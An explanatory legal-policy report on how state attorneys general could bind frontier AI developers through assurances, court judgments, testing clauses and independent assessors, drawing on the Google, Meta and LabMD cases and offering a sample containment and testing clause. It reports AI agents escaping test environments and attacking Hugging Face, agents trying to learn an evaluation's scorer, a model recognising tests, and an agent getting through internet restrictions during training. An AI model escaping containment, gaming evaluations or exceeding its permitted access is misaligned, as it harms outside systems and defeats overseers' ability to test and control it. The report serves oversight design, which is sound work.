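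Google's settlement with 40 states used one negotiated text, with local changes. Massachusetts filed its version of the *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* in Suffolk Superior Court, while the New Jersey copy is stamped by the Division of Consumer Affairs, a state agency. If Google broke a promise, each of the 40 attorneys general could sue under their own state's enforcement statute, and the breach might not prove the same thing in every state.

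The terms are mostly about disclosure, but some change the product. Google had to:

- notify users who had either setting on, and tell them how to turn it off
- let users disable a setting and delete its data in one continuous flow
- delete location data from Web & App Activity within 30 days of collecting it, where the data came from a device or an internet address
- assess the privacy impact internally before materially changing how it uses or shares precise location data.

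A user or an outside researcher can check the first two. The privacy assessment is harder to check because Google need only document it internally and need not reach any particular result. A frontier developer would probably prefer that kind of term for its safety evaluations.

Google reports to Nebraska's AG each year and also sends the reports that an outside assessor already writes under a 2011 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order. Massachusetts can ask Nebraska for copies but must keep them confidential as far as state law permits. The last annual report is due in December 2026, but most of the duties run until June 2028, so for the final 18 months the states will have to rely on the assessor's last report, complaints and their own inquiries.

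Some states refused to join the multistate deal. The Washington State Attorney General's Office sued Google by itself and obtained a consent decree and nearly $40 million, which it estimates was more than double what it would have received under the deal. The office has a reason to praise its own decision, but the payment to Massachusetts supports its estimate. Massachusetts received $9.3 million, and Washington has only about a tenth more people. The conduct terms in Washington and California also centred on telling users more about location tracking. Suing seems to have brought these states more money and a court order, without clearly changing Google's behaviour more than the assurance did.

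### When an AG should accept one

Assurances have a mixed record on speed, which is usually the first argument their defenders make. Pieces settled within months, but Google took about four years. An assurance avoids the time litigation would take, but it can't shorten an investigation in which the company is slow to hand over documents or 40 offices have to agree on a text.

The company also avoids a lawsuit. The main benefit is avoiding discovery, the stage in which the other side can demand internal records and question employees under oath. Avoiding the complaint itself matters less, because an assurance can be as detailed as a short complaint. The Google assurance sets out the AGs' findings in 36 numbered paragraphs, and the Earnest assurance has about 40 paragraphs of allegations.

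The best argument for assurances in frontier AI may be that they are easy to amend. Earnest and the AG can change theirs by signing a document, without a hearing. A test that is useful when a developer signs may within a year be too easy for the developer's next model. The two sides could replace it in a week, but they could weaken it just as quickly. Massachusetts law requires the AG to file the original assurance, but section 5 does not mention amendments. An AG who wants this flexibility should promise to publish every change.

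The sanction for breaching an assurance is weak unless the parties add to it, and often no judge reviews whether the terms are adequate. Publicity depends largely on the AG. Texas filed the Pieces assurance weeks before Paxton announced it, and a New York assurance could in principle stay unpublished in the AG's files. The AG keeps some leverage in Texas and Massachusetts, which both allow the matter to be reopened. But Earnest's release uses the words "fully" and "finally", and a developer would probably ask for the same wording.

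An assurance therefore suits violations that a company can cure by doing what the law already requires. In New York these would include a late incident report, a transparency report missing on the day of release, an overdue summary of internal-use risk, or a framework that omits one of the ten required topics. Anyone can see whether the company delivered the document on time, and the presumption works well because the promise and the legal duty are the same. An assurance with terms like those in Pieces also suits a misleading safety claim, if the AG believes that correcting the claim is enough.

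It is less clear whether an assurance suits a developer that ignored its own framework. If the developer skipped one evaluation through carelessness, an assurance on the Earnest model, with direct court enforcement, could work. If its agents have repeatedly escaped from test environments, as California alleges of OpenAI, the state needs terms that go beyond the statute and a way to enforce them within days. Earnest's notice procedure alone could take two weeks, while the attack on Hugging Face lasted two and a half days.

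The 15 states led by Iowa that are seeking records from OpenAI have not sued as a group, so they could still settle through an assurance. Iowa signed the Google assurance. The states would find it easier to agree on terms covering what OpenAI tells the public about its testing than on how OpenAI should run the tests. Any state that wanted more could file its own case, as Washington did.

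## Stipulated judgments entered by a court

A state that has already sued, as California has sued OpenAI, usually ends the case with a stipulated judgment. In August 2026, Meta and 29 states used one to end a federal lawsuit over teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram. No state has made a similar deal over frontier AI, so the Meta judgment is the best recent guide to what such a deal might contain.

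### How a judge approves a deal

A court can enter a judgment only in a case that someone has filed, so Bonta filed a complaint against Google in 2023 even though the company had already agreed to the settlement terms. If the two sides have not yet agreed, the state files only the complaint, and a proposed judgment may follow years later. The states sued Meta in October 2023 and proposed a judgment on August 26, 2026.

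The judge reviews the deal without deciding who would have won. In their *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), the states and Meta set out the test that federal courts in California use. The judge should approve a deal that is fair, reasonable and equitable and does not violate the law or public policy. The judge presumes the deal is valid if the parties negotiated at arm's length, and the states and Meta could point to more than two years of talks involving technical experts. The terms must also fall within the general scope of the complaint and further the aims of the law on which the complaint is based. The judge does not have to consider whether the states could have got more.

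Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the judgment on the day the parties filed their motion, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. She knew the case well, having refused in June to decide it for Meta before trial. But outsiders had no time to object. State consumer settlements generally don't have the 60-day public comment period that federal antitrust settlements go through.

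A settlement with OpenAI would go to a state judge in San Francisco, who would apply a similarly light test. The California Supreme Court held in 1990 that a judge may reject a stipulated judgment if it is contrary to public policy or rests on a wrong rule of law.

The scope requirement makes the wording of the complaint important. Bonta's complaint challenges how OpenAI runs its tests as well as what it told the public, so duties to isolate test environments would clearly fit. A complaint about advertising alone, like the Texas case against Pieces, would be a weaker basis for them. Within that scope, a consent decree can provide broader relief than the court could have awarded after a trial, as the US Supreme Court held in *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986).

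A federal court also loses its power to enforce a settlement once the case closes, unless its order keeps jurisdiction or includes the settlement's terms. The Meta judgment does both.

### What a judgment adds to an assurance

The main thing a stipulated judgment adds is contempt, a court's power to punish or coerce a party that disobeys its order. The AG returns to the same court and has to prove only that the company violated the order, not the underlying law. A developer that skipped a promised outside evaluation could not defend itself by arguing that SB 53 doesn't require one.

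The order has to be clear, though. Federal judges should not hold a party in civil contempt if there is a fair ground of doubt about whether the order covered its conduct. A duty to use "appropriate" containment would leave a lot of doubt.

The penalties for violating a stipulated judgment depend on the court. A federal judge can impose daily fines, with no fixed cap, until the company complies. California's general contempt statute allows at most a $1,000 fine and five days in jail for each act, though a judge can also jail someone who is able to comply until they do. The UCL adds a civil penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction, counted daily if the violation continues. A violation that continued for a year would cost at most about $2.2 million, a trivial amount for a large frontier developer. An AG settling with OpenAI in state court should therefore write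 larger penalties into the agreement. Without them, the threat of jail for individual executives may be a stronger deterrent than any fine.

A judgment also creates a public record, including the complaint and the order, but that record contains only what the parties put there. A judgment against OpenAI would not reveal what happened in its undisclosed incidents unless Bonta insisted on a statement of facts.

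The third difference is that a judgment is easier to enforce against a successor. An ordinary contract binds the company that signed it, but often not a buyer of its assets. Courts can enforce an order against a buyer that knew about it and carries on the same business, and settling parties usually add a clause to that effect. Frontier developers restructure often enough for this to matter. Bonta would want a judgment to bind both of the OpenAI entities he sued, along with any company that later acquired the models.

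### Inside the Meta judgment

Sources differ on how many states took part. MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026) gives 27 attorneys general, while the motion lists 29 states as plaintiffs. Mealey's' *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026) reports that the wider settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Some of the additional states had sued Meta in their own courts. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* refers to judgments by more than one court, so Meta may have to answer to several judges. News From The States lists Florida, New Mexico and Texas as the only states outside the deal. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion.

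The settlement ended a trial that had begun in Oakland on August 18. Only California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were trying their claims; the other states were to follow. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, report that the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, had just started testifying and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was due to take the stand. Because of the settlement, Zuckerberg did not have to testify at this trial.

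The document has three parts. The consent judgment is the court's order. It incorporates the settlement agreement, which sets out the payments, the release and the enforcement rules. The injunctive terms govern how Meta runs Facebook and Instagram. Because the agreement is part of the judgment, the court can hold Meta in contempt for breaking a promise that appears only in the agreement.

Many of the injunctive terms are specific enough for a judge to enforce. Meta must respond within six hours to 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). It must hide like counts from users under 18 and offer them a feed that doesn't use personal data to choose posts. It must also stop making deceptive statements about its safety features. An independent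 auditor will check compliance, and most of the duties last ten years. Some terms become stricter if other platforms accept similar ones:

| Term | If Meta acts alone | If rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Default daily limit for teenagers | Two hours | One hour |
| Default night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Total payments over ten years | $12.2 billion | $17.1 billion, if the rivals also pay |

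Parents can lift both limits. The table gives the reported range for the 47-state settlement. Meta says it is holding back about $5.3 billion, more than the $4.9 billion gap in the table, apparently because Meta's figure includes Texas. Reports differ on what YouTube and TikTok would have to pay. Ortutay and Chan say the two companies would split a sum equal to what Meta is holding back. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, says each would pay about $5.3 billion.

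Meta must notify its directors and executives of the settlement. A federal injunction binds a company's officers only if they have actual notice of it, and an executive who has received the terms can't easily claim ignorance in a contempt hearing. In a frontier AI settlement, the AG would want the company to notify the people who approve training runs and test environments as well as the board.

Only the parties can enforce the judgment. A parent whose child gets around the time limit can't sue to enforce it, although JURIST notes that the settlement does not release individuals' and schools' separate claims. Under similar terms, Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for the damage it suffered but couldn't enforce California's judgment. If the attorney general lost interest, or a successor had other priorities, nobody else could enforce it.

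The agreement also has a dispute-resolution procedure. Such procedures usually let the company explain or correct a problem before a judge hears about it. That is reasonable for a disagreement about notification settings but would be dangerous if agents had escaped from a test environment, so a frontier AI settlement should let the state go straight to court in an emergency.

### Parity clauses

A parity clause adjusts a settlement when someone else gets better terms. The Meta agreement has parity clauses for both sides. The participating states can claim better terms that another state wins from Meta, and Meta can claim better terms that the states give to a rival.

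A clause that lets a state share in better terms won by other states can be worth a lot of money. Mississippi, Florida and Texas had this right under their settlements with the tobacco companies in 1997 and early 1998. After Minnesota got a better deal in May 1998, the three states together collected more than $4 billion extra.

Several states could soon be negotiating with OpenAI at once. California is suing, Iowa leads 15 states seeking records, and Alabama announced its own investigation the same week it settled with Meta, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc* (2026). Iowa's group could settle early if its agreement included a parity clause, which would entitle it to any better terms California later won. The company would resist California harder as a result, because paying California more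 would mean paying Iowa's group more too.

Unlike a payment to one state, a testing duty can protect people in other states. If California made OpenAI isolate its test environments, people in Iowa would be safer too, since OpenAI would have little reason to keep separate environments for each state. A parity clause would let Iowa enforce the duty itself, which could matter if California's next attorney general neglected the case. But the parties would have to agree on what counts as a better term. One state might win monthly tests by the company's own staff and another a yearly test by outsiders, and if the clause said only "more favorable," a judge would have to choose between them.

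The clause protecting the company matters when one state settles with several developers. If Bonta settled first with OpenAI and promised it parity with later settlements, then gave Anthropic lighter duties because its incidents were less serious, OpenAI could demand the lighter duties too. Bonta could avoid this by limiting the clause to developers with comparable incidents or by refusing to include it. A developer would push hard for the clause because strict testing would delay its models while competitors released theirs.

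The Meta deal's tightening terms are a better answer to that worry. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said that the framework "will only work if all our peers join us". A frontier developer could likewise accept a short period of outside testing before it uses a new model internally, and a longer one once its main competitors agreed to the same. The state would get some testing immediately, and the developer would not face the longer delay unless its main competitors did too.

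Withholding money until rivals sign is harder to defend, because it gives the states a financial reason to pursue YouTube and TikTok, apart from the merits of any case against them. Under a similar term, a state that settled with OpenAI would receive more money if it got Anthropic to sign, whatever Anthropic's safety record. An AG could keep the duties that tighten and fix the payments whether or not rivals sign.

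### Was the deal too weak?

The Wisconsin Department of Justice (2026) called the Meta settlement the largest state consumer-protection settlement with a single company outside the tobacco cases. Critics say Meta is paying too little for its size. Spread over ten years, the payments equal 0.6 to 0.9 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue each year. The four states in the trial were reportedly seeking about $200 billion. Meta had estimated its possible exposure at $1.4 trillion, which legal experts considered unrealistic.

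New Mexico's $942 million award is a more useful comparison, at roughly $440 per resident. California's share of the settlement, $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion, comes to about $40 to $55 per resident. The critics have a good point on money alone, though an appeal could still reduce New Mexico's award.

Others object to the conduct terms. The privacy group EPIC, in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), said that more would be needed to address the data practices behind the harms. Calvert lists complaints from the opposite direction: that stronger age checks threaten privacy and anonymity, that the First Amendment would stop a legislature from imposing some of the changes, and that the deal amounts to "regulatory capture via litigation". The last complaint also applies to frontier AI, because a rich developer could agree to expensive tests that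 it already runs and then press for smaller competitors to accept the same burden.

Calvert answers that nobody gets everything in a compromise, but that is true of every settlement and does little to defend this one. Bonta argues more persuasively that Meta must make the changes within months and that a court can enforce them. A verdict would have covered four states at first, and appeals could have delayed any order for years. The states could also have lost, because the June ruling left the main disputes, over deception and harmful design, for trial.

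It is not yet known whether the changes will help teenagers, since the judgment was less than three months old in mid-November. The bargain makes sense if speed matters more than the size of the payment. Speed probably would matter more in a frontier AI case, because a developer may release several new models while a verdict is on appeal.

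## Writing testing duties that a court can enforce

Some promises, such as Meta's promise to hide like counts from teenagers, are easy to write clearly enough for a court to enforce through contempt. A duty to test a frontier model properly is much harder to write that clearly, because testing involves many choices about method and effort, and the people who know most about those choices usually work for the company.

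### Why vague orders fail

Under Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction must state its terms specifically and describe in reasonable detail what it restrains or requires. Under California case law, judges similarly don't hold anyone in contempt unless the order was clear, specific and unequivocal.

An order that only tells a company to obey the law is normally not enough. It adds no new duty, yet it turns every later dispute over the statute's meaning into a contempt hearing. In *NLRB v. Express Publishing* (1941), the Supreme Court refused to let the National Labor Relations Board impose an order that broad on an employer for refusing to bargain with a union. Judges are more willing to repeat a statute's wording when it is exact. A court would probably uphold an order to report incidents within 72 hours, the deadline in the RAISE Act, but not an order to stop "unfair"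 business practices.

The leading case on vague technical duties involved LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory. Its billing manager had installed LimeWire, a file-sharing program, which exposed a file containing the personal details of 9,300 people. The FTC ordered LabMD to maintain a security program "reasonably designed" to protect such information, but the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit vacated the order in 2018.

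In *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, Judge Tjoflat (2018) imagined how the FTC would enforce the order. The agency tells a judge that LabMD's program lacked some measure, x. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program doesn't need x, and the FTC's expert disagrees. The order gives the judge no way to choose between them, so the FTC cannot prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence. If the judge required x anyway, he would be rewriting the order at a contempt hearing. The FTC could then return to demand y and z, and the court would end up managing the business.

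The opinion also describes an order that might have worked. If the FTC had complained only about LimeWire, it could have ordered LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorized programs. But the FTC challenged LabMD's whole security program.

State AGs may be tempted to do the same to OpenAI. California's suit seeks secure testing environments, and Florida's AG has asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's frontier work without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. A judge would need far more detail to enforce either. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other AGs provide a better starting point in a letter to OpenAI, where they complain that the company failed to confirm that its isolated testing environment was in fact isolated. An order to check the isolation before every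 test would resemble the LimeWire order.

The LabMD decision binds only federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, and it concerned an order that the company fought, whereas a settling company agrees to its order. Agreement makes the order hard to attack on appeal, but it doesn't help a judge who must decide years later what "reasonable" required. In *The LabMD Case and the Evolving Concept of “Reasonable Security”*, Boshell thought that the decision put the enforceability of the FTC's existing consent orders in question. She also explains that the agency chose general wording because it was neutral about technology and relied on industry standards that evolve. That is a serious advantage for an order meant to last 20 years, as LabMD's was. A more exact order is easier to enforce at first but may be useless by the third model release.

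### Requiring a process

The company can promise to take particular steps at particular times. The FTC's 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is the best example involving AI. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters without testing the system's accuracy, and that employees acting on false matches had followed customers, searched them or called the police. The order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years.

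Rite Aid had to assess any other automated biometric surveillance system, and any facial recognition system it used after the ban, before deploying it and at least once a year afterwards. The assessments had to cover accuracy and whether errors fell more heavily on people of a particular race or sex. Rite Aid could not use a system without "competent and reliable scientific evidence" that its results were likely to be accurate. The parties could dispute what that phrase requires, but the FTC has used it in advertising cases for decades, so a judge would have precedents to consult.

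The ban was easier to enforce than the testing terms, since an inspector can see whether a shop uses facial recognition. It is unknown how well the testing terms would have worked for facial recognition, because Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025 while the ban was still in force.

Process terms fail when a company complies but learns nothing. A developer could run a required evaluation with little effort and record a reassuring result. Earnest's yearly tests, which have no passing score, have the same weakness. Process terms work better for containment, because the right step is fairly obvious and its result is hard to fake. A settlement could require an engineer who did not build the test environment to try to reach the internet from inside it within 24 hours before each evaluation, and to record the attempt. If the attempt succeeded, the evaluation could not start.

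### Setting a number

In June 2022 the federal government settled a housing discrimination case against Meta. The government had alleged that Meta's software skewed the audience by sex and race in choosing who saw housing ads. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build a "Variance Reduction System" to make the people who see an ad more closely match the people the advertiser made eligible to see it.

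Variance here is the distance between those two audiences, measured with a statistic called the Earth Mover's Distance. With two groups it is easy to picture. If women make up 50 percent of the eligible audience and 58 percent of the actual one, the variance for sex is 8 percent. The targets fix the share of ads that must stay under a given variance. A joint letter to the judge from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) sets out these minimums for housing ads shown more than 1,000 times:

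| Variance allowed | By April 30, 2023 | By August 31, 2023 | By December 31, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 82.6% of ads | 87.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, 10% or less | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, 5% or less | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% |

A second set of slightly lower targets covers all housing ads shown at least 300 times. A judge could enforce either set by comparing two numbers.

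When Meta signed in 2022, nobody had set these numbers. The two sides had until December, later extended to January 9, 2023, to agree on them. If they agreed, the settlement would run until June 27, 2026; otherwise it would end almost at once and the government could go back to court. An AG could use the same arrangement in a frontier AI case. The developer would sign quickly, engineers from both sides would spend six months setting the thresholds, and the lawsuit would resume if they could not agree.

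The two sides also chose a consulting firm, Guidehouse, to verify the results. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* says that Meta had to provide any information necessary for this, with the court settling disputes. But Guidehouse did not have access to detailed data from the reporting period, so it created artificial data to check Meta's calculations. It also recorded, on Meta's word, that Meta had set some parameters while working with the Justice Department, including the 50 percent probability at which the method assigns a user to a racial group. For the period beginning in September 2023, Guidehouse found, as Meta had, that 81.3 percent of ads shown at least 300 times met the 10 percent limit for race, against a target of 80.1 percent.

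Meta met the target with 1.2 points to spare. A company has little reason to go much beyond a number that satisfies the court. The targets also stopped rising after December 2023, two and a half years before the settlement ended, and up to 39 percent of the more widely shown ads could still miss the 5 percent limit for race. Even so, the settlement is the strongest precedent for a technical duty that a court could check. Meta's judgment with the states in August 2026 has similar terms for age checks. Biometric Update's *Meta agrees to enhanced age assurance in $18B settlement* quotes a trade association as saying that commercial methods may have a false positive rate of at most 3 percent for users aged 13 to 15, and 10 percent for those aged 16 and 17, with an independent tester certifying the result.

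Frontier AI lacks an equally obvious quantity to measure, and even a count of bad behavior can mislead when a company runs many agents at once. Suppose a model attacks no outside system in 1,000 test runs. Its true rate of attack could still be as high as about 0.3 percent. If 700 agents, roughly the number in the Hugging Face attack, each had an independent 0.3 percent chance of attacking, the chance of at least one attack would be 88 percent. Showing that this chance is no higher than 5 percent would take about 41,000 clean runs. Numerical targets for model behavior therefore need to account for how many copies the developer runs, and a settlement should pair them with containment duties.

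### Borrowing an outside standard

A settlement can also refer to a standard that someone else maintains. When the hotel group Wyndham settled with the FTC in 2015 over stolen card data, it agreed to annual audits against the payment card industry's security standard. This worked because the standard already existed, card companies kept it current, and trained auditors could certify whether a business met it, so a judge would need to see only the certificate.

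Nothing comparable exists yet for catastrophic risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and has no pass mark. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI demands more on evaluations, but it relies heavily on terms such as "appropriate", which would revive the LabMD problem. A planned industry standards body may produce a better candidate. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form the body by early 2027 and have tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

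A company under a court order could then help to write the standard that defines its own obligations. If the settlement adopts the standard "as amended", the industry can also weaken the order without asking the AG or the judge. If it adopts the version in force at signing, the duty will become outdated, as any fixed test does. The parties could use the version in force at signing as a minimum and apply later versions only where they are stricter or the AG agrees in writing.

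### Holding a company to its own framework

SB 53 already requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so an AG might be satisfied with a judgment that repeats this duty. The company can hardly call a framework it wrote impractical. But a February 2026 dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex shows that such a term might achieve little.

The model was the first that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for special safeguards on such models to stop them acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred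 "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, which it believed the model lacked.

OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release. That seems like good practice, but failing to do it would be a weak basis for a contempt finding if the wording really was ambiguous.

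The safeguards also depended on whether the model had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI has said it has no definitive way to assess. It relied on proxy tests and the opinions of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for autonomous work. A judge asked to enforce the framework would have heard one expert on each side and found nothing in the text to decide between them, as in the hearing Tjoflat described.

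The Midas Project made another complaint in September, about the Frontier Governance Framework, a second document that OpenAI had published in May. The framework provides for rating each new model from one to three in four categories of risk, including loss of control. The group said that OpenAI had published no such ratings for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the missing material included risk assessments for loss of control. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the Preparedness Framework remained its main approach and that the newer document explained how its practices fitted regulatory requirements. An order to follow "the company's framework" would leave a judge to work out which document it meant.

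Developers do sometimes act on their thresholds. In September OpenAI decided that Astra had crossed its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, which triggered stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The company applied its own rule against its short-term commercial interest, but it alone decided whether the rule applied.

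A settlement can make this method safer by attaching a dated copy of the framework and providing that later changes take effect only after notice to the AG. It should also require the company to submit any doubtful interpretation to the AG in writing before a release, so that the company cannot rely on an ambiguity it discovers afterwards.

### Tests that go out of date or that models can game

A fixed test in a settlement has to stay useful through several generations of models, and recent tests have not lasted long. In July 2025 the research group Epoch AI released Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, and the best model solved about 5 percent of them. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version and Epoch had declared the tier saturated, meaning the problems had become too easy to show which of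 the best models was stronger. Tier 4 became saturated within 14 months, while most of Meta's duties to the states last ten years.

Tests of long tasks face a different limit. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In May 2026 it said that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks are slow to build because people have to complete them first to set the baseline. Yet OpenAI's agents spent about two and a half days on the Hugging Face attack, well beyond the range that METR considers reliable.

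Models can also recognize when they are being tested. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its system card disclosed that the outside evaluator Apollo Research had declined to give a formal assessment. The model had remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. In the July attack, METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, while Hugging Face had thought they were after the answers, and either would have made the test results worthless.

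Saturation does the most damage when a high score counts as a pass. If a settlement allows release once a model refuses 95 percent of dangerous requests on a fixed list, every model will soon pass, perhaps because developers trained on similar requests. If a high score on a test of dangerous capability instead triggers a restriction, saturation means that every new model triggers it. The company will then complain that the test is too strict, and it will have a reason to help write a better one. An AG should prefer this second kind of test, although it gives a company an incentive to make its models look weak.

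### A sample clause

The following clause, for a judgment against a large frontier developer, covers hacking ability and combines process terms with numbers. The numbers are starting points for negotiation, and the parties should run the test on models already in use before agreeing on final numbers.

> (1) The Developer must submit each frontier model, as SB 53 defined that term on the date of this judgment, to the Tester before anyone uses the model outside the teams that train and test it. The Developer must resubmit it after further training that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and every six months while it remains in use. (2) The Tester is [named organization], or a successor that the Attorney General and the Developer both accept in writing. The Developer must pay the Tester's fee whatever the result. It must give the Tester complete records of every attempt and at least 20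 working days with the model, with refusals and output filters switched off. (3) The Tester must spend at least 400 staff hours improving the model's performance on practice networks, and must then have the model attack each of the 20 simulated computer networks in Annex A at least 50 times. The Developer must supply the best-performing tools and prompts that it has used with the model. If the model's recorded reasoning mentions a test in more than 5 percent of attempts, the Tester must revise the networks and repeat the attempts. (4) If the model, without human help, copies the marked file from the main server of three or more networks, the Developer must keep the model within the teams that train and test it until the Tester has spent at least 200 staff hours trying, and failing, to get the same result from the version that the Developer plans to use or release. (5) The Tester must write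 a new Annex A every 12 months, and within 60 days after learning that any part of the annex has become public or entered training data, and must file it with the court under seal. Any model that met the condition in clause 4 under the old annex must also meet it under the new one. If the new annex is late, the Developer must treat every new model as having met that condition.

The trigger depends on computing power because the developer's logs record it, which avoids arguments about whether a model is "significantly" new. The threshold for retesting is 1 percent of SB 53's threshold. The clause also requires a test every six months, because a developer could stay under the retesting threshold with many small rounds of training, or make an old model more dangerous by giving it better tools. The testing duty starts before internal use because one of the models in the July attack was unreleased,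 but it would still miss an incident during training. thezvi notes that OpenAI paused training in September after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions. Only a containment duty, such as the isolation check before each session, could prevent such an incident.

Naming the tester avoids a later dispute about who is "qualified". Paying the fee regardless of the result removes one obvious source of pressure on the tester. The 20 working days are meant to prevent the problem Apollo had with Opus 4.6, though even that may be too short if the networks need revising. Developers would object strongly to the delay. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, and a four-week test would take up most of that month. Terms that tighten once rivals sign, like those in the Meta judgment, would help address this objection.

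The paragraph on effort matters most, because a weak attempt to bring out a model's abilities produces a reassuring result. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that used features designed by OpenAI. If the puzzles had been a test for danger, a tester without OpenAI's features would have badly underrated the model. The duty to hand over the best tools is meant to prevent that error, and the state could prove a breach by finding a better tool in the company's files than those it handed over.

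Repeated attempts catch abilities that show up only occasionally. A model that breaks into a given network 5 percent of the time would fail a single attempt 95 percent of the time, but would fail 50 attempts in a row only about 8 percent of the time. Fifty attempts is still a compromise, because it would miss an ability with a 1 percent success rate about 60 percent of the time, while at least one of 700 agents trying independently would almost certainly succeed. The 5 percent limit on remarks about testing is weaker protection, since a model may recognize a test without writing that down.

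A judge can easily check a count of marked files. The state would prove a breach with dates, hours, attempts and files, leaving the parties' experts little to disagree about. Requiring three networks prevents one badly built simulation from holding up a release. A model such as Astra, which OpenAI places above its Critical threshold, would probably reach three. The parties would then bargain mainly over the second half of the paragraph, where the tester tries to defeat the safeguards. Two hundred hours is modest compared with the effort a hostile government could put in.

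The clause also gives the tester no power to grant or refuse permission. Both sides define in advance which test result restricts the model and which releases it. Developers should find this easier to accept than a tester with a veto. thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* quotes OpenAI's position in June 2026 that the federal testing center should evaluate models and recommend mitigations, "not to approve or block deployments." That was about a government agency, but OpenAI would probably make the same objection to a private tester with a veto. It has shown that it will hold back a model over test results, as it did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of honesty and of staying within the scope of a task.

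Replacing the annex every year limits the value of a leak. Leaks are a real danger because the developer's computers will probably run the model during the test and could record every network it attacks. Requiring each new annex to still catch the old models stops the parties from quietly relaxing the restriction by writing harder networks. If real defenses improve so much that this rule becomes unfair, the developer can ask the judge to change the order. The developer is penalized for a late annex even when the tester is slow, which is harsh, but otherwise the developer would gain from every delay.

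## Independent assessors under privacy and data-security orders

The tester in the sample clause would examine one dangerous ability in each new model. Someone also has to check whether the company keeps its other promises, such as isolating its test environments and recording incidents. In privacy and data-security settlements, an assessor usually does this, typically every two years. The FTC has required such reviews since the early 2000s, and state AGs have adopted the practice. Facebook's assessments are the best known, because the assessor did not flag the problems behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

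### How an assessment works

Facebook settled with the FTC after the agency accused it of breaking privacy promises to its users, and the order took effect in August 2012. According to *Will public release of privacy audits be the wave of the future?*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, the order required an outside review within 180 days and another every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose and paid the reviewer, the accounting firm PwC. The Daily Herald reported that the FTC was supposed to approve and monitor the process, and that the agency's leaders recognized the potential for conflicts of interest.

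The company's management lists its privacy controls, meaning the policies and procedures that are supposed to protect users' data, chooses the criteria for judging them, and asserts in writing that the controls work. The assessor then examines that assertion, in a kind of review that accountants call an attestation. PwC's (2018) report on the two years to February 11, 2017, which became public in redacted form, says that management based its assertion on "Company-specific criteria". *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) quotes a security expert who compared this kind of review to a high jump in which the company designs its own bar and the assessor certifies that the company cleared it.

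PwC listed its methods as inquiry, observation and inspection. These can be demanding, but Gray warns that "inquiry" may only mean asking employees routine questions and hearing them repeat management's assertions. PwC then gave an opinion on whether the controls worked well enough to provide "reasonable assurance" that users' information was protected.

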